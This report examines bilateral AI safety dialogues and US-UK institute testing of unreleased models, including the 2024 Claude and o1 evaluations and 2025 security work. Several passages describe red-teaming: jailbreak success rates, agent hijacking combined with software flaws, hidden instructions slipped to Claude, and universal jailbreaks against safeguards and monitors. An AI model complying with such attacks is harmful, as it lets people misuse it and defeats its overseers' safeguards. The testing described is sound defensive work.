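# Bilateral AI safety dialogues and cooperation on testing

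## What is a bilateral AI safety dialogue, and what counts as real cooperation on testing?

A bilateral AI safety dialogue is a recurring official exchange between two governments about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, with or without a written agreement. Several pairs of governments have started one since November 2023. That month, officials from many countries met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping discussed AI at a summit near San Francisco. The pairs include close allies, such as the United States and the United Kingdom, as well as the United States and China, which are rivals.

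Bilateral dialogues can produce very different results, as two events in 2024 show. On 14 May, mid-level American and Chinese officials met in Geneva, expecting no tangible outcome, and did not produce a joint document. On 19 November, the American and British AI safety institutes published more than forty pages of methods and results from their tests of one AI model, an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They had tested it before its developer, the American company Anthropic, released it. The American institute (US AISI) has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the British one (UK AISI) became the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

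### What a test involves

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. The simplest kind is an exam, such as the multiple-choice questions on practical biology that US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe in the November 2024 report. Human experts also answered those questions to provide a baseline. In a more complex kind, the model gets a task and tools, such as a command line. The testers' software sends the model the task description and a record of every step so far. The model writes out its reasoning and proposes a command, which the software runs in a sealed-off environment. The software adds the output to the record and repeats the process until the model reaches the goal or runs out of time. To test safeguards, testers try to trick the model into answering requests it should refuse.

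Anyone can test a model that is already on the market, but testing an unreleased one requires access from its developer. The two institutes relied on their own agreements with AI companies for this access, which a pact between two governments does not by itself provide.

Testers also need tasks, computing power, skilled staff and time. The institutes' staff spent some of that time checking the test itself. They first ran a trial version on a small set of tasks and read the results by hand, looking for faults that made the model seem weaker than it was. They corrected those, ran the full set, and still found a few bugs at the end. The US AISI and UK AISI report acknowledges that longer tests with more resources would support firmer conclusions, and that ordinary users would probably discover techniques the testers had missed.

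Scores also depend on testing choices that a headline number doesn't show. One common measure, Pass@N, is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in N attempts. If a model has a 20% chance of solving each task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it scores 20% with one attempt. The same model scores 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, with ten.

The number of tasks also affects how precise a score is. The institutes gave their uncertainty as a standard error, which is the standard deviation of the task scores divided by the square root of the number of tasks. If a model solves half of 24 tasks, the standard error is about ten percentage points. If it solves half of 400, the standard error is two and a half. So two institutes may report different cyber scores for the same model for reasons unrelated to the model, unless they settle the details of the test beforehand. Whoever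 settles those details has design authority, which is the power to decide what a test measures, which models it covers and what method it uses.

Governments want to test models before release for much the same reason that they want cars crash-tested before sale, a comparison the Carnegie Endowment (2026) draws. A developer can still fix a weakness found before release, but once it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), it can never recall the copies. Pre-deployment testing does not amount to approval, and the American and British institutes warned readers not to take their results as a sign that the model was safe or fit to release.

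### Dialogues, memoranda, partnerships and commissions

Governments have several ways of organising their contacts on AI, and the labels they choose are a poor guide to the contents.

A dialogue commits the two sides to little more than meeting. When Washington and Beijing established theirs in September 2026, both governments said in nearly the same words that its purpose was to "exchange views on risks and benefits", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). They also agreed on an incident channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents, but neither government's passage in the article mentions testing.

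A memorandum of understanding records intentions, normally without legal force. Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary, signed one with her American counterpart on 1 April 2024. In her statement to UK Parliament (2024), she listed what the two countries "intend" to do, including a shared approach to evaluations and at least one joint testing exercise on a publicly accessible model. The U.S. Department of Commerce used the same verb. "Intend" is a weak verb, but outsiders can check whether the promised test takes place.

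In a partnership between institutes, ministers announce work that technical bodies carry out. The Government of Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK*, for example, declares an intent to advance collaboration on AI safety, including between the British and Canadian institutes. Such a partnership can be based on a memorandum, so the two categories overlap.

A bilateral commission requires more, because it is a standing body of two governments with named members, a written mandate and rules of procedure. The closest match in AI is a joint advisory group between Canada and Italy. According to the Government of Canada's *Canada-Italy Joint Advisory Group (JAG) on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Terms of Reference*, each country appoints a co-chair and six further members for renewable two-year terms. The group meets two or three times a year, and more than half of each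 country's members must attend. Its secretariat is drawn partly from the two embassies. The group meets all the formal requirements of a commission, or nearly all. But it advises on research collaboration in fields like health and transport, it has no shared budget, and its mandate does not include testing models.

The United Kingdom and Qatar launched a "joint AI research commission" during the Amir's state visit in December 2024. The UK Government's *UK and Qatar launch project to boost artificial intelligence collaboration* shows that it was a study, led by a London university with a Qatari partner and paid for from a British fund. Queen Mary University of London's *UK-Qatar Joint AI Research Commission Final Report* lists three expert workshops and a set of recommendations, but no testing.

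So no pair of governments appears to have a commission, in the strict sense, for AI safety testing. After their May 2026 summit, the United States and China set up a Board of Trade, which has an agricultural working group and held its first meeting on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. A general dislike of standing bodies therefore does not explain why the two countries chose a looser form for AI. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, proposes a firmer structure, with a coordinating group, technical subgroups and agreed procedures for notifying incidents and reviewing them afterwards. The proposal is modelled on an existing arrangement between the two militaries for avoiding accidents at sea.

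### Working side by side and working together

The label on an agreement settles little, so it makes more sense to look at what the two sides do. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) divides cooperation into coordination and collaboration. Coordination means that parties acknowledge shared viewpoints or agree to pursue common goals "independently and in parallel", while collaboration means that they pursue shared goals jointly. The paper's example of coordination is a ministerial statement from the 2024 Seoul AI summit, in which 27 countries and the European Union affirmed a shared intent without undertaking any joint work. Its example of collaboration is the testing by the American and British institutes. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that scholars do not agree on how to use these words.

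The second example, the Claude test, was only partly collaborative. The institutes write that each "ran independent tests", but that they worked together on methods and on interpreting the findings. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) puts "joint" in quotation marks and describes the testing as parallel. By the definitions above, the running of the tests was closer to coordination, while the discussion around them was collaboration. Official reports use "joint" for both, so it helps to check who designed the test and who ran it.

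A case that fits a stricter definition of joint testing took place that same autumn, although it involved three countries. According to NIST, the US standards agency that housed the American institute, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all ran the same three benchmarks on Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had already released, and their experts met weekly to coordinate the work and analyse the results. At least two of the benchmarks were probably too easy by then to tell good models apart. The institutes knew this but went ahead because they wanted to learn how to run a test together rather than produce new findings. The closer form of cooperation therefore produced the less informative result about a model, so testing that is more joint is not necessarily better.

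### A yardstick

The scale below was created for this report and does not come from any treaty or official document. It sorts cooperation on testing into five forms, ordered by how much the two sides commit to each other.

1. Exchange of views. Officials tell each other what worries them and what they are doing about it.
2. Exchange of test methods. One side hands over something that the other can use: tasks, code, a procedure for scoring.
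3. Parallel testing. Two bodies run their own tests on the same model and compare results.
4. Joint testing. Two bodies design or run the same test together.
5. Mutual recognition. Each side accepts the other's results instead of repeating the tests, roughly as American and European drug regulators do with many factory inspections.

A further question for every form of cooperation is whether the findings changed a model or a decision. For example, a developer might fix a safeguard or delay a release, or a government might rewrite a rule. The American and British institutes gave Anthropic their first findings before the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, early enough to allow changes, though this doesn't prove that any were made.

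The other question is whether each side would have done the same work alone. Carnegie reports that Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, developed its own evaluations for extreme risks, and that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said its results resembled his company's. The two organisations are in rival countries and had worked separately. If a dialogue had been running between them at the time, its sponsors could easily have claimed credit for the similar results.

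An invented agreement between two countries shows how the yardstick works. Ardia is a large country where the leading AI developers have their headquarters. Belmor is smaller and has a capable testing institute but no leading AI developers. They sign an agreement with six clauses.

Clause 1 commits officials to meet twice a year to discuss AI risks. This is an exchange of views, and either side can break the commitment only by not attending.

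Clause 2 commits both sides to "share best practices for testing models before release". Ardia's institute would be sharing test methods if it sent Belmor its tasks and the software that runs them, but only exchanging views if it sent someone to present slides. Real governments use this wording too. In November 2026 the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a plan for the United States and China to exchange practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, according to UA.News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*.

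Under clause 3, each institute tests one unreleased model a year and passes its results to the other. This resembles parallel testing, but the institutes don't have to pick the same model, and if they pick different ones there is little to compare. The bigger problem for Belmor is that every model worth testing belongs to a company in Ardia, and the clause doesn't bind companies. If Ardia's government can tell those companies to refuse, Belmor can test only when Ardia allows it. That would be subordination, in which one partner can test, publish or decide only with the other's permission.

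Clause 4 provides for one joint test a year, which the institutes design and run together on a publicly accessible model. It is the testing clause most likely to be honoured, because nobody needs permission to test such a model. Because the findings come after the model's release, they can lead to a repair but cannot delay the launch.

In clause 5, each side promises to "take into account" the other's results "where appropriate". Each side keeps all its own tests, so this is not mutual recognition, though a press office might call it that.

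Clause 6 requires each government to report serious AI incidents to the other within a day. This incident channel falls outside the five forms because it involves no testing, but it may still be the most valuable of the six clauses.

Suppose that two years later, the institutes have tested the same unreleased model once under clause 3. Belmor's staff found a way around its safeguards that Ardia's had missed, and the developer closed the gap before release. The answer to the first question is clearly yes. On the second, Ardia would have tested the model anyway but missed the flaw, and Belmor would not have had access to the model. The work done under clause 3 is enough to make this real cooperation.

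If both institutes had found the same thing and changed nothing, it would be harder to say whether their work counted as real cooperation. Agreement between independent testers is useful because it makes a result more believable, but it is much less useful than a repaired safeguard.

### What talks can do without tests

Some dialogues that stop at the first form achieve so little that nothing would be lost if they ended. A former American diplomat writes in ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that past US-China efforts "devolved into energetic airings of grievances" or failed because of unrelated issues, but insists that talking is the first step. Manoj Harjani made a similar case about the Geneva meeting in RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), arguing that although no outcome was expected, it set a precedent and could lower the risk of miscommunication.

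The most concrete benefit of a dialogue is that officials know whom to call in a crisis. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* describes two hypothetical crises, one in which thieves steal and spread a leading model's weights and another in which a compromised AI system attacks infrastructure in several countries. American officials would need to quickly reach Chinese counterparts who understand the technology. The paper argues that existing hotlines are too slow and lack expertise, among other shortcomings. Such contacts have to be built before a crisis, and *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) likewise argues that Washington and Beijing should make a habit of talking before one occurs.

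Leaders can also reach understandings that testing could not produce. In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

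Some people would consider a dialogue successful without binding results, and would prefer that the talks never go further. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* supports discussing shared concerns and setting up crisis channels because neither would constrain American developers, and it warns against any drift towards enforceable limits.

Calling a dialogue a "ritual" therefore requires evidence. One can check whether each side has named a contact who will answer calls, whether the agenda has moved from worries to methods after a few rounds, and whether the channel stays open when relations worsen. The US-China military hotline has a discouraging record on the last point. Beijing suspended it in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to restore it in November 2023, but contacts through it remained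 limited, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*.

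## What did the US and UK institutes do when they tested models together?

The American and British institutes had existed for only a few months when their governments signed the memorandum of 1 April 2024. The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), a published summary of the text, lists five things the institutes intended to do: develop a shared approach to evaluations, carry out a joint test on a public model, do research together, look into exchanging staff, and share information "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts". The reference to contracts limits what they can share, because an institute that gets a model from a company under a private agreement can pass on to its foreign partner only what that agreement allows.

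The summary contains no deadline, budget or named model, but two weeks later Donelan (2024) told Parliament in *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* that the institutes were already aligning their scientific approaches.

In the autumn of 2024, the US and UK institutes tested two models that companies had not yet released, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. These are the partnership's best-known tests, but they were not quite what the governments had promised. The memorandum mentions a model that anyone can use, which fits the three-country pilot on Llama 3.1 better. Tests of unreleased models were also harder to arrange. Both models are long out of date, and their scores are no guide to what current systems can do, but the tests are still the most detailed record of how the two institutes worked together.

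### Testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release

Anthropic gave US AISI and UK AISI access to the upgraded Claude for a limited period before releasing it on 22 October 2024. Staff at the institutes did their trial runs, corrections and full tests in that period. The institutes do not say how many days it lasted.

The faults the institutes corrected were mundane. In the biology test, American staff saw in the logs that the model's commands often failed over details such as special characters, so they adjusted the tools. British staff discovered only after their full cyber run that changes to their own infrastructure were causing a tool to time out, and that they had left the name of the target machine out of the model's instructions. Fixing these two problems raised the model's scores. In a few other cases, the model had found the right answer but submitted it in the wrong format because the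 instructions were ambiguous, and staff counted those answers as correct by hand. Errors like these make a model look weaker than it is, which is more dangerous in a safety test than making it look stronger.

For comparison, the institutes also tested three models that were already public: the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o. If a new model is no better at hacking than models people have used for months, its release probably adds little hacking risk. The institutes had tuned their testing software mainly for the two Claude versions, which could make the new model look better than it was. They accepted this because they wanted a cautious estimate of whether it was significantly better at tasks that could cause harm.

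The table gives the main scores for capabilities. The cyber figures are Pass@10.

| Domain | Institute | Test | Upgraded Claude | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | US AISI | 1,166 multiple-choice questions | Below human experts in three of five categories | Similar |
| Biology | UK AISI | Unpublished | – | – |
| Cyber | US AISI | 40 public challenges | 32.5% | 35% |
| Cyber | UK AISI | 29 challenges at "technical non-expert" level | 90% | 82% |
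| Cyber | UK AISI | 14 challenges at "apprentice" level | 36% | 29% |
| Software and AI development | US AISI | 9 machine-learning tasks | 57% | 46% |
| Software and AI development | UK AISI | Software engineering | 66% | 64% |
| Software and AI development | UK AISI | Machine learning | 5% | 0% |
| Software and AI development | UK AISI | General reasoning | 47% | 35% |

#### Biology

US AISI used five of the eight categories in LAB-Bench, a public set of questions about practical laboratory work. Of these questions, 600 were about DNA and protein sequences and only 33 were about planning multi-step cloning procedures. The rest covered laboratory protocols, figures and tables.

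The model did about as well as PhD-level experts on tables and clearly worse on cloning, protocols and figures. It did slightly better than the experts on sequences, but only when US AISI let it run Python with biology packages. This comparison seems fair, since the experts also had tools. The same packages made no clear difference on cloning.

By the institutes' formula, the standard error is at most about two percentage points on 600 questions, but it can reach almost nine on the 33 cloning questions. US AISI considered cloning one of the categories most relevant to misuse, so an important result was also one of the least precise. The questions also tested general laboratory skills rather than knowledge of weapons. US AISI suggested that a better test would have people carry out real laboratory work with AI assistance.

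UK AISI wrote that it was "not publishing its findings in this domain at this time", which implies that it had findings on biology. It gave no reason, but it may have had a good one, since details of what a model can do in dangerous areas of biology might help people who want to cause harm. Without the findings, nobody outside the two governments can check whether the institutes agreed about biology.

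#### Cyber

Both institutes used "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model has to break into a practice system and find a hidden string of text. The format is popular with testers because software can check the answer.

UK AISI took 15 of its 47 challenges from a public competition. Its staff and outside experts wrote the other 32 privately, partly to reduce the risk that the model had seen the answers in training. Experts then graded the challenges by difficulty. The "technical non-expert" level corresponds roughly to a software engineer with little security knowledge, and the "apprentice" level to someone with one to three years in the profession.

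The upgraded Claude model solved five of the 14 apprentice-level challenges (36%), and the June version solved four (29%). With a standard error of about 13 points, one extra challenge is weak evidence that the upgraded model is better at this level.

British staff also helped the model with some challenges it had failed. On one, it found two of three weaknesses but couldn't finish, even with hints. On another, a tester gave it the right strategy and part of the code, and it still didn't produce a working attack. These were only a few challenges, but they suggest that a little human help would not have been enough for the model to solve the ones it had failed.

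US AISI used Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges from four professional-level competitions. The upgraded Claude solved 13 and the best comparison model solved 14, a difference smaller than the measurement error. No model solved a challenge that had taken the first human team more than 75 minutes.

The British results suggested a modest improvement on the June version, and the American results suggested almost none. The two sets of results are compatible, because the institutes used different challenges and neither difference was large, but a government that had seen only one set could easily have come away with a different impression. Some of the British challenges were private, so UK AISI could also compare the model's performance on public and private challenges, which US AISI could not do with its all-public set. The model did slightly worse on the private ones, which might mean it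 had seen some of the public answers before, but UK AISI considered the sample too small to be sure.

#### Software and AI development

US AISI asked the model to make machine-learning programs more accurate or faster. On its scale, 0% is the unimproved program and 100% is the best human result. The upgraded Claude averaged 57% (standard error seven points), and the June version averaged 46% (standard error five points). The report's summary gives 48% for the best comparison model, but the results table gives 46%. US AISI did not consider the improvement statistically significant.

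UK AISI used 14 families of tasks, just over half of them adapted from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. The clearest gain was in general reasoning, which included finding information on the web and interpreting data. The upgraded Claude scored 47%, compared with 29% for the June version and 35% for GPT-4o. In software engineering, the two Claude versions were almost level. The machine-learning score of 5% came from only two tasks, each of which would take a human expert at least an hour.

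UK AISI disclosed problems with its data. It had run some tasks fewer times than planned, and it may have counted some technical faults as failures by the model.

#### Safeguards

The two institutes cooperated most directly when they tested safeguards. Both used jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model answer requests it would normally refuse.

UK AISI had developed one of its jailbreaks against the June version of Claude and used it unchanged on the upgraded model. With this jailbreak, the June version had complied with 98.7% of harmful requests from HarmBench, a public collection, on the first attempt. The upgraded version complied with 77.8% on the first attempt and 97.8% within five attempts. Anthropic's upgrade therefore made the attack less reliable but did little to stop an attacker who could retry.

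Some jailbreaks work but degrade the model so much that its answers are useless. To check for this, UK AISI applied the jailbreak to harmless science questions, and the model's accuracy fell only from 60.6% to 60.1%. In a separate test, the model acted as an agent with simulated tools, and a simple attack raised its score for carrying out harmful tasks from about 6% to 71%. One of two further public attacks worked better on the upgraded model than on the June version, and the other worked worse.

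US AISI tried four jailbreaks, also on HarmBench requests, and had an AI model rate each reply from 1 (useless) to 5 (exceptionally helpful). Without a jailbreak, 98% of replies got a 1, but with any of the four, at least half got a 4 or 5. US AISI staff had calibrated the AI grader on only 50 replies, which they had rated by hand without a written rubric, so the exact ratings are somewhat uncertain, but the difference is too large for this to explain.

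Two of the four jailbreaks US AISI used came from UK AISI, including the one UK AISI had developed against the June version. Both institutes also took their requests from the same three HarmBench categories, so they tried that attack on much the same requests. UK AISI counted whether the model complied, while US AISI rated how useful its answers were. Both found that the safeguards failed. This is the closest the report comes to one institute replicating the other's work.

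Neither institute tested defences outside the model, such as a company's monitoring of its users, so even these results don't show how easy it would have been to misuse Claude in practice.

### How joint was the Claude test?

The overview accompanying US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* described the exercise as "separate but complementary tests". On the five-step scale, this is a fairly loose kind of parallel testing. The institutes used different tasks, so they could compare their conclusions about the model's cyber and software skills but not their scores.

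The institutes did exchange methods, the second step on the scale. Besides the jailbreaks, US AISI related its cyber challenges to the British list of hacking skills. It also adapted its cyber and machine-learning tests to Inspect, an evaluation framework that the British institute had built and made freely available. Sharing software may last longer than a joint report because staff who use the same framework can rerun each other's tests.

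There was no mutual recognition. Neither institute published anything to suggest that it had skipped a test because the other had done it.

The two institutes would probably have done most of the same work alone, since each had its own agreements with AI companies and its own tests. Without the UK institute, US AISI's published results would have included two jailbreaks instead of four, a small but definite loss. The combined coverage of their tests is a stronger argument for the partnership. The UK institute had private cyber challenges and tests of agents carrying out harmful tasks, while the US institute published biology results.

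It is harder to find any effect on the model or on Anthropic's decision to release it. Anthropic had the initial findings in time to act on them, but the institutes do not describe any change that it made. The limits of the testing support the institutes' warning against reading the results as approval. They had not set a pass mark, and they had tested only a few areas for a short time. They also warned that an updated version might behave differently.

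The joint testing could not stop a release and did not demonstrably change one, so it was a long way from oversight. It still had some value, mainly because two new government bodies learned how to get a company's unreleased model, test it in several areas and publish the results without falling out with the company or each other.

### The second test: OpenAI's o1

The institutes repeated the exercise with o1, which OpenAI released on 5 December 2024. US AISI and UK AISI each ran their own tests, discussed methods and interpretation, and gave OpenAI initial findings before the release. They tested biology, cyber, and software and AI development, but this time not safeguards. The version they received lacked some of the protections OpenAI planned for the public one, so a safeguards test would have been of limited use. UK AISI again withheld its biology findings.

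The early version of o1 also had trouble using tools and formatting its output. Staff changed the testing software to help the model recover from errors, then ran all the tests. They found more problems, fixed what they could and ran all the tests again. Even so, UK AISI wrote that it had too little time to assess the upper limit of the model's cyber abilities.

The two institutes' cyber results diverged more for o1 than they had for Claude. In the American test, o1 solved 18 of the 40 Cybench challenges (45%, with a standard error of eight percentage points), while the best comparison model solved 14. o1 solved every challenge that any other model had solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them had. Experts from the US National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped review records of the attempts. In the British test, o1 solved 79%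 of the non-expert challenges, while the upgraded Claude solved 90%.

The report gives two different scores for o1 on the British apprentice-level challenges. The summary gives 46%, the same as the upgraded Claude, but the results section gives 36%. The summary is probably right, because the results section lists 13 challenges at this level. Six out of 13 is 46%, and no whole number out of 13 comes to 36%. The slip is small, but it makes o1 appear worse than Claude instead of equal to it, and there is little room for error with so few challenges.

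On software and AI development, o1 did no better than the models it was compared with. It averaged 48% on the American machine-learning tasks, against 49% for the best comparison model. In the British tests it scored 50% on software engineering, compared with 67% for the upgraded Claude, and 57% on general reasoning, almost the same as o1-preview. Its problems with tools may have lowered its scores. In one set of UK AISI tasks, where the model had to notice if its tools were faulty, o1 succeeded only 24% of the time, compared with 73% for o1-preview.

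US AISI made its biology test harder by rewriting 200 of the multiple-choice questions as open-ended ones. Scores generally fell, so some of the models' apparent knowledge had come from eliminating wrong options. But some of the open-ended answers that US AISI marked wrong were off by only one, such as 380 for a DNA fragment 379 units long. On the standard questions, o1 seemed weaker than the experts in every category except tables, though it matched them on cloning when US AISI took its most frequent answer from 20 attempts.

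US AISI tested the June version of Claude on its machine-learning tasks for both reports, and the model averaged 46% in the Claude report but 30% in the o1 report. Anthropic had not changed the model, but US AISI had changed the number of attempts and the limits on each attempt. One of the nine tasks is also missing from the second results table, although leaving it out of the first would have lowered the score by only about two points. Some of the drop may be chance. Still, a single institute got very different scores for the same model within weeks, which shows how much two institutes need to agree on the details beforehand. The shared approach to evaluations promised in the 2024 memorandum was meant to deal with this problem, but the reports show that the institutes had only partly achieved it.

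### The security work of 2025

In 2025 the institutes looked for weaknesses that companies could repair, and most of the published details of this work came from the companies. Compared with 2024, there is much better evidence that the testing changed something but much less information about how the testers did it.

The American institute, by then renamed CAISI, tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI had early access to the product and later attacked the released version. It found two new security flaws that, under certain conditions, could have let an attacker control the computers the agent had access to in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

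CAISI first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to attackers. It then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents, producing an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI wrote that it fixed the flaws within one business day. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reports that OpenAI's engineers first dismissed the flaws, but OpenAI's post, the more direct source, attributes that judgement to CAISI.

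UK AISI instead tested the safeguards meant to stop people from using ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 for biological attacks, starting in May 2025. OpenAI gave it unusually deep access, including prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with some protections removed, and the reasoning of the AI systems that monitor conversations. OpenAI also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. UK AISI then searched for "universal" jailbreaks, which are single methods that work on many harmful requests.

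UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI attacked again, with meetings about once a week. This cycle continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI changed the product in response to some and trained its monitoring systems further in response to others. It also corrected settings that had let harmful material pass in or out without triggering any check.

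OpenAI says some of these weaknesses would have been much harder for ordinary attackers to discover without the testers' access. It also says that, by the end, a universal jailbreak required sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings along the way that OpenAI would probably have banned the attacker.

The work with Anthropic followed a similar course. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a voluntary relationship that began with consultations and grew into continuing access at several stages of a model's development. CyberScoop reports that the government testers found several ways to slip hidden instructions to Claude, as well as a new universal jailbreak that standard detection tools missed. Anthropic considered the jailbreak so serious that it restructured its safeguards instead of patching them. CyberScoop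 does not specify which institute made each finding.

#### Whose word is it?

Most of these claims rest on the companies' own accounts, including the one-day repair, the success rate of the attack on ChatGPT Agent and the restructuring at Anthropic. Even the British institute's verdict that OpenAI's safeguards had become substantially stronger comes from OpenAI's post.

The institutes confirmed the outline of the companies' accounts. The UK AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says that both companies gave the institute in-depth access, including tools and details of safeguards that are not public. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) mentions "concrete security improvements" that resulted from CAISI's work. Both statements refer readers to the companies' posts for the findings, and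 neither contains data.

Some of the companies' claims are easier to believe than others. OpenAI had little reason to invent a flaw that let outsiders take over its users' sessions, so its report of the weaknesses is credible. Claims about how well the repairs work are more convenient for the company, and these accounts include no public test results to support them. Some secrecy is unavoidable, since a full description of a jailbreak would let others use it. But the institutes could have published the attacks' success rates before and after the repairs without describing the attacks, much as they published success rates for unnamed jailbreaks in 2024.

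OpenAI argues that continuing collaboration can achieve more than a single test before release. The results seem to support this, because finding a weakness, fixing it and testing again is more useful than measuring it once. Companies also benefit from hearing about weaknesses privately and writing the public account themselves.

#### How much of it was bilateral?

The 2025 work is stronger evidence that testing changed a model or product than that the two governments cooperated. OpenAI describes two separate projects, in which CAISI examined the security of an agent and UK AISI examined safeguards against biological misuse. Both covered ChatGPT Agent, but OpenAI does not say that the institutes compared results, which even parallel testing, as defined here, requires.

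NIST wrote that CAISI had completed its evaluations "in partnership with" the UK's AI Security Institute, which also praised the collaboration. The two may well have exchanged methods or findings privately, as they did in 2024. Their statements give no examples, so outsiders cannot tell whether working together helped either institute find more.

The repairs are easier to trace to the companies' willingness to open their systems than to the institutes' cooperation. The work required deep access, and an institute that had it could have done the same work without a foreign partner.

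### What followed

On 18 September 2025, six days after the companies published their posts, the American and British governments signed the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal*, which covers AI, nuclear energy and quantum computing. It has one clause on the two institutes, which were to work towards best practices in measurement and standards, improve their understanding of the most advanced models, and exchange staff.

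The 2025 clause is vaguer than the 2024 memorandum about what the institutes should do together. It specifies no joint test, shared report or deadline. The agreement is not legally binding and commits neither side to spending money. It provides for a ministerial working group and yearly discussions of progress, but these cover the whole agreement, so AI testing would compete for attention with reactors and quantum computers.

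A week later, NIST described the institutes' continuing work in almost the same words as the clause. Neither text announces a successor to the Claude and o1 reports.

The institutes' cooperation had always depended on companies choosing to give both of them access. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that in 2026 Anthropic did not give UK AISI access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. The British institute therefore could not help test the model in time for Anthropic to change its safeguards before launch.

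## What happened to British testing when Washington asked to see new models first?

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. Later that month, the press reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from UK AISI until American officials had tested them. By 12 October, a British minister had announced that the institute had access. The short dispute followed a summer in which the American government took much more control over who could use the most capable models.

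### The limits on foreign users

On 2 June, Donald Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the National Security Agency decides which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". The threshold is classified. Developers can give the government such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", and can work with the government to choose those partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using the scheme as a basis for compulsory licensing.

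Ten days later the government used a compulsory power instead. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for "any foreign national", according to the directive quoted in RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company shut the models off for everyone because restricting access by nationality was so awkward. The government cited national security, and it disagreed with Anthropic about how serious a suspected jailbreak was.

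Britain spent the following weekend lobbying for an exemption. A source close to Trump told the Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, but the EU lost it within days. On 26 June the US government let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to selected American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the directive, which had been in force for 18 days.

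eWeek reports that UK AISI was able to test Mythos 5 even though Anthropic otherwise limited the model to American organisations.

In early August the administration announced that it had finished the framework for voluntary reviews. Fortune (2026) reported that it did not disclose the framework's contents or when companies would start using it. That month CNBC, citing two unnamed people, reported that the government was in practice choosing who got early access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* notes that the White House insisted participation was voluntary.

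### Mythos 5.1

When Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1, it said the model was available only to "a set of U.S. organizations". It added that it was coordinating with the American government to extend access to more partners, including international ones, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

UK AISI could still test a closely related model, Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released to the public on the same day. AWS (2026), which sells access to it, describes Mythos 5.1 as the same underlying model with its full cyber and biology capabilities retained. But Fable 5.1 has safeguards that block some of the most dangerous work. The institute could check how well those safeguards held, but it could not easily measure what the model would do for someone who got past them. It also had to wait until launch day to start.

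The Financial Times broke the news about a week later. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes the decision as the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of testing before a release. Unnamed British officials worried about a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies. The Cabinet Office replied on the record that the institute still worked with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, before its public release the previous week.

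The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed the gap in a letter to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. De Zoete wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). Mint quotes him as also writing that the institute's "trusted relationships" let it test a range of models that represented jumps in capability across the industry. Byrne (2026) did not mention Mythos 5.1 in his letter of 7 September, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, but objected that the institute had taken almost two months to respond to his committee's request for a meeting.

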